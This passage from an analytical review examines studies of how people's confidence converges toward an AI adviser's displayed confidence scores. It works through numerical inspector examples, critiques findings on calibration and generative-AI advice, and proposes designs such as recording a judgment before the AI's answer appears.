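| With feedback | 0.32 | 0.18 (not significant) |

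The AI's role made no detectable difference, so even people who only watched the AI seem to have converged toward its stated confidence. Participants' accuracy did not change across the three stages, so improvement is unlikely to explain their increased confidence.

However, every participant worked with an AI that displayed its confidence, so the study cannot separate the effect of seeing those scores from the effect of practice. Most participants started out less confident than the AI, so anything that made people more confident over time would have narrowed the average gap. The paper argues against a general rise in confidence because some people who started above the AI's level became less confident. But unusually high averages tend to be lower when measured again, so a general rise combined with ordinary fluctuation could produce the same pattern. A group that made all 120 predictions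 alone would show how much practice contributes. Another group could work with an AI whose scores averaged 60 percent, since convergence would then lower most people's confidence.

### Three changes that look alike

Suppose an inspector is 70 percent sure that a part is faulty, and her aid then displays its answer with a confidence score of 60 percent. Her confidence could change for three reasons.

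She may take the low score as a sign that the part is hard to judge, perhaps because it is smudged. If smudges also make her less accurate, she should become less sure. But if the aid's answer matches hers and their errors are unrelated, the odds that the shared answer is right are 0.7 × 0.6 to 0.3 × 0.4, so she should be 78 percent sure, which is more than either rating. Or she may drift toward 60 percent simply because the screen shows that figure.

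Only the first two changes are responses to evidence about the part. They are hard to tell apart from copying because all three often shift her confidence in the same direction. For example, if the aid agreed with her and displayed 90 percent, all three would make her more confident.

Researchers could separate the explanations by recording a first answer and confidence rating, showing different parts of the aid's output on different cases, and then asking for a second rating. They could also raise all the aid's scores by 15 points for some participants and tell those participants about the increase. The table shows how confidence should change under each explanation.

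| Reason for the change | Score without the answer | Answer without the score | Scores raised by 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning how hard the case is | Falls after low scores, rises after high ones | Little change | No further change |
| Agreement with the aid | No change | Rises after agreement, falls after disagreement | No further change |
| Copying the aid's tone | Moves toward the score | No change | Rises further |

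The last column is the most useful for separating copying from learning about difficulty, because a person who knows the scores are 15 points too high can subtract 15. Researchers would also need some cases with no output from the aid, since people may change their ratings just because someone asks for them again.

*As Confidence Aligns* rules out part of this list. Participants rated each answer before seeing the AI's output, so they could not have been responding to its score or its agreement on that profile. They could still have drawn conclusions from earlier profiles. In the adviser groups, the AI agreed with about 69 percent of first answers, and someone who never learned the correct answers might have taken this as a sign that they were doing well. Feedback would weaken that inference by showing people their own mistakes. The paper prefers the explanation that people imitate the AI,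 but the smaller convergence with feedback fits both explanations equally well.

### What convergence costs

Convergence can mean that a person's general level of confidence approaches the aid's, or that her rating for each case comes to copy the aid's score. The second does more harm to her decisions about when to override the aid.

Suppose the inspector is right on 85 percent of the half of the parts she feels surer about and on 55 percent of the rest. Her aid is right on 95 percent of the half with high confidence scores and on 65 percent of the rest. Her stated confidence and the aid's displayed confidence match these percentages, and her confidence and errors are unrelated to the aid's. If she follows the more confident answer in each disagreement, she overrides the aid only when she is 85 percent sure and it displays 65 percent. She then makes 850 correct decisions in 1,000, compared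 with 800 for the aid alone.

| Her stated confidence | Correct decisions if she gives way on ties | Correct decisions if she tosses a coin on ties |
|---|---|---|
| 85 or 55 percent, as before | 850 | 850 |
| 95 or 65 percent, after her average rises to the aid's | 850 | 825 |
| A copy of the aid's score | 800 | 750 |

In the second row, her confidence ratings are still higher for her better answers than for her worse ones. The rise in her ratings does little harm if it stops there. If they rose another five points, she would override the aid whenever they disagreed about a part that was in the half the aid was less certain about, or that she felt surer about, and her score would fall to 800. Subtracting the excess from her ratings would correct this.

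Nothing can improve the result in the third row. A copied rating contains no separate information about her answer, so every disagreement is a tie. If she uses the rating to decide which of her answers to defend, it misleads her, because it is higher where she is more likely to be wrong. She and the AI disagree on 380 parts. On 160 of these, the copied rating is 95 percent, but she is right on only 11 percent. On the other 220, the rating is 65 percent and she is right on 56 percent.

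Partly copying the aid's confidence does less harm than fully copying it. If she moved halfway from 85 percent toward the aid's 65, she would still be more confident than the aid, but by 10 points instead of 20. Random variation could then more easily push her rating below the aid's.

Researchers could easily mistake copying the aid's confidence for better self-knowledge. If the same parts are hard for both the inspector and the aid, the aid's confidence scores also help predict her accuracy, so copying them could raise her confidence ROC area across all parts. To detect the damage from copying, researchers would have to separately analyze the cases where she and the aid disagree.

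*As Confidence Aligns* measured average confidence, so its main result concerns a shift like the one in the second row. It also reports that more accurate participants were slightly more confident in the first stage (r = 0.17), but not in the second (0.06) or third (0.03). With 270 people, a drop of that size could be due to chance. These correlations also compare people with one another, so they do not show whether anyone became worse at telling their own right answers from wrong ones.

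The paper links poor calibration to poor use of the AI. Among the 90 people with an AI adviser, those with larger calibration errors made more harmful overrides (r = 0.34) and were less accurate in their final decisions (r = −0.22). They also gave up fewer right answers for wrong advice (r = −0.23), as expected if many of them were overconfident. When the computer chose the more confident answer, larger calibration errors went with a bigger loss of accuracy (r = −0.43). But differences in skill at predicting incomes could explain these results, as with the similar correlations in *Are You Really Sure?*, so the correlations do not show that convergence caused the errors.

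### When convergence improves calibration

Convergence improves a person's calibration if the AI's confidence is closer to her accuracy than her own confidence is. Someone who is right 64 percent of the time but feels 90 percent sure is overconfident by 26 points. Moving to 80 percent confidence would reduce this to 16 points. The same move would increase overconfidence from 6 points to 16 for someone equally accurate who feels 70 percent sure.

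In the stage with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its confidence could only make their calibration worse. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, and 44 were underconfident. Both of these groups could improve their calibration by moving closer, although the underconfident could overshoot. The paper supports this division with strong correlations between calibration error and distance from the AI's confidence, but these follow largely from arithmetic. If a person's accuracy is 64 percent and the AI's confidence is 80 percent, a person whose confidence is between those figures can only move closer to the AI's confidence by moving further from their own accuracy.

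An AI whose stated confidence matches its accuracy is a good model only for people who are about as accurate as it is. The paper suggests pairing overconfident people with AIs that express less confidence. This might make those people less confident in their own answers, but it would also make the AI's correct recommendations less persuasive. People who compare the two ratings might override the AI more often, because its confidence would fall at once and theirs only gradually.

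Some convergence between people's confidence and the AI's is correct, because someone who has mostly adopted the AI's answers should be about as confident in them as the AI's record justifies. Participants with an AI adviser also rated their confidence in the final decision. Their average confidence was typically 3.0 points from the AI's for final decisions, compared with 7.9 points for first answers. About 88 percent of their final answers matched the AI's, which was right 80 percent of the time.

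### Confidence after advice from generative AI

Chatbots usually give advice without a numerical confidence score, but the advice may still change how people judge their own work. In the first experiment of *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, 200 people planned four events, such as a camping trip and an office open day. Before planning each event, they rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7. They could then request advice that GPT-4 had written in advance, and they did so for 81 percent of events. GPT-4 also scored each participant's plan by how many steps of a model plan it contained.

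Less confident people requested advice more often and copied more of it. Plans contained 55 percent of the model steps when people had requested advice and 27 percent when they had not. The relationship between confidence and completeness also differed depending on whether people had requested advice (p = 0.046). More confident people wrote slightly less complete plans with advice and seemed to write more complete ones without it, although the second estimate was too imprecise to rule out no relationship.

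The paper concludes that advice disrupts metacognition. But participants rated their confidence before seeing any advice, so the advice changed their plans and could not have changed those ratings. A person with little confidence who copies a thorough answer produces a thorough plan. Her doubts about her own planning then no longer predict how good the plan is, though they may still be an accurate judgment of what she could have done alone.

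In the second experiment, 300 people planned four events, and the researchers randomly assigned about half of the people to see advice for the second and third events. More confident people wrote more complete plans, and the advice did not significantly change this relationship (p = 0.154). The researchers attribute the difference from the first experiment to people's own decisions to rely on the AI. This is plausible because those who doubted themselves most could seek the most help in the first experiment. However, one result was only just significant and the other was not, which is weak evidence that the two experiments really differ.

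The paper also concludes that advice makes people more confident in themselves, but in the second experiment, average self-confidence after the task was the same with and without advice. Among people who saw advice, the later rating followed the earlier one less closely. Those who started with low confidence ended a little higher than similar people who saw no advice, and those who started with high confidence ended a little lower. This looks more like a pull toward the middle than a general boost. The advice did not affect people's confidence about the fourth event, which everyone planned alone. Two pieces of advice may be too few to have a lasting effect, whereas participants in *As Confidence Aligns* saw 40 numerical scores.

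Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, give a fuller account of the admission-test experiments with ChatGPT. In the second of these, people with and without ChatGPT overestimated their total scores about equally, but their confidence in individual answers gives a more favourable picture of AI use:

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
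|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 67% | 49% |
| Confidence in right answers, out of 100 | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence in wrong answers, out of 100 | 83 | 73 |
| Area under the confidence ROC curve | 0.62 | 0.61 |

If these ratings can be read as probabilities, people were overconfident by about 18 points with ChatGPT and 27 without it. The gap was smaller with ChatGPT because accuracy rose more than confidence did. In both groups, people's confidence was about equally poor at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that using ChatGPT worsened either overconfidence or this ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, although people who used it were more confident in their wrong answers.

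Participants overestimated their scores partly because they overestimated ChatGPT. After the first experiment, they thought it would have got 17.7 of 20 questions right alone, about four more than it averaged. A few impossible answers above 20 distort this estimate, but the subgroups without them gave similar averages. Participants' estimates of what they could have scored without AI stayed at about 11.6 from before the task to after it. For many participants, confidence in an answer was mostly confidence in ChatGPT. Fernandes and colleagues classified 59 percent as relying heavily on it, typically pasting in the question without examining the reply.

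People who rated their technical understanding of AI higher overestimated their scores slightly more in both experiments (correlations of about 0.2). In the second experiment, their confidence also distinguished right from wrong answers less well (r = −0.21).

*Designing Against Deskilling* likewise found no significant difference in discrimination between people who had used only AI and people who had used none. Their average ROC areas on the final test were 0.70 and 0.75, respectively. These estimates are imprecise, so AI use could have lowered the area by as much as 0.14 or raised it slightly.

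### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One safeguard is to have people record an answer and a confidence rating before the AI's answer appears. The inspector's rating for that part then cannot be copied from the aid's score. If she and the aid disagree, she can compare its score with her first rating instead of with how confident she feels after reading the screen. The record also lets her employer check how often she is right when she disagrees with the aid.

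The event-planning experiments give some indirect support. In the second experiment, the researchers secretly removed three important steps from the advice for each event. People who saw no advice included 25 percent of the missing steps in their plans, while people who saw it included 18 percent. The researchers assigned the advice at random, so seeing it seems to have stopped some people from adding steps they would have thought of alone. Writing a plan beforehand might have preserved those ideas. More confident people included more of the missing steps, with or without advice, so self-confidence was some guide to who had something to add.

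But in *As Confidence Aligns*, every participant judged each case before seeing the AI's answer, and their general level of confidence still approached the AI's. Judging first keeps the AI's answer on the current case from affecting a person's confidence rating, but it doesn't remove the influence of earlier cases. It may still have reduced the convergence, which the study couldn't test because no group saw the AI's answer first.

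Committing to an answer can also make people reluctant to give it up. That helps when they are right and the aid is wrong, but someone less accurate than the aid is wrong more often than right when the two disagree. Suppose judging first makes the inspector keep her answer in another 10 percent of her 380 disagreements with the 80 percent accurate aid, chosen without regard to who is right. She gains 14 correct decisions and loses 24. For this reason, Cau and Spano's personalised aid showed some overconfident people its recommendation first.

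The evidence is mixed on whether answering first improves accuracy. In the reanalysis of predictions about rearrest, people who answered first lost less accuracy from following the AI too often or too rarely, but slightly more from following it in the wrong cases. In the adviser groups of *As Confidence Aligns*, people who had already answered still gave way to the AI in about three-fifths of disagreements.

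Feedback may be a useful addition, since it reduced convergence while the AI was present and no significant convergence remained afterward. Where correct answers take months to arrive, an employer could mix in old cases with known outcomes and have people judge them without the aid. Researchers could also use those cases to test fairly whether it helps to judge before seeing the recommendation. People who see the recommendation immediately leave no record of their own first answer, but researchers could compare both groups' confidence on the unaided cases. They could then run the aid separately on those cases and check how well people's confidence separates right from wrong answers when the aid disagrees with them.
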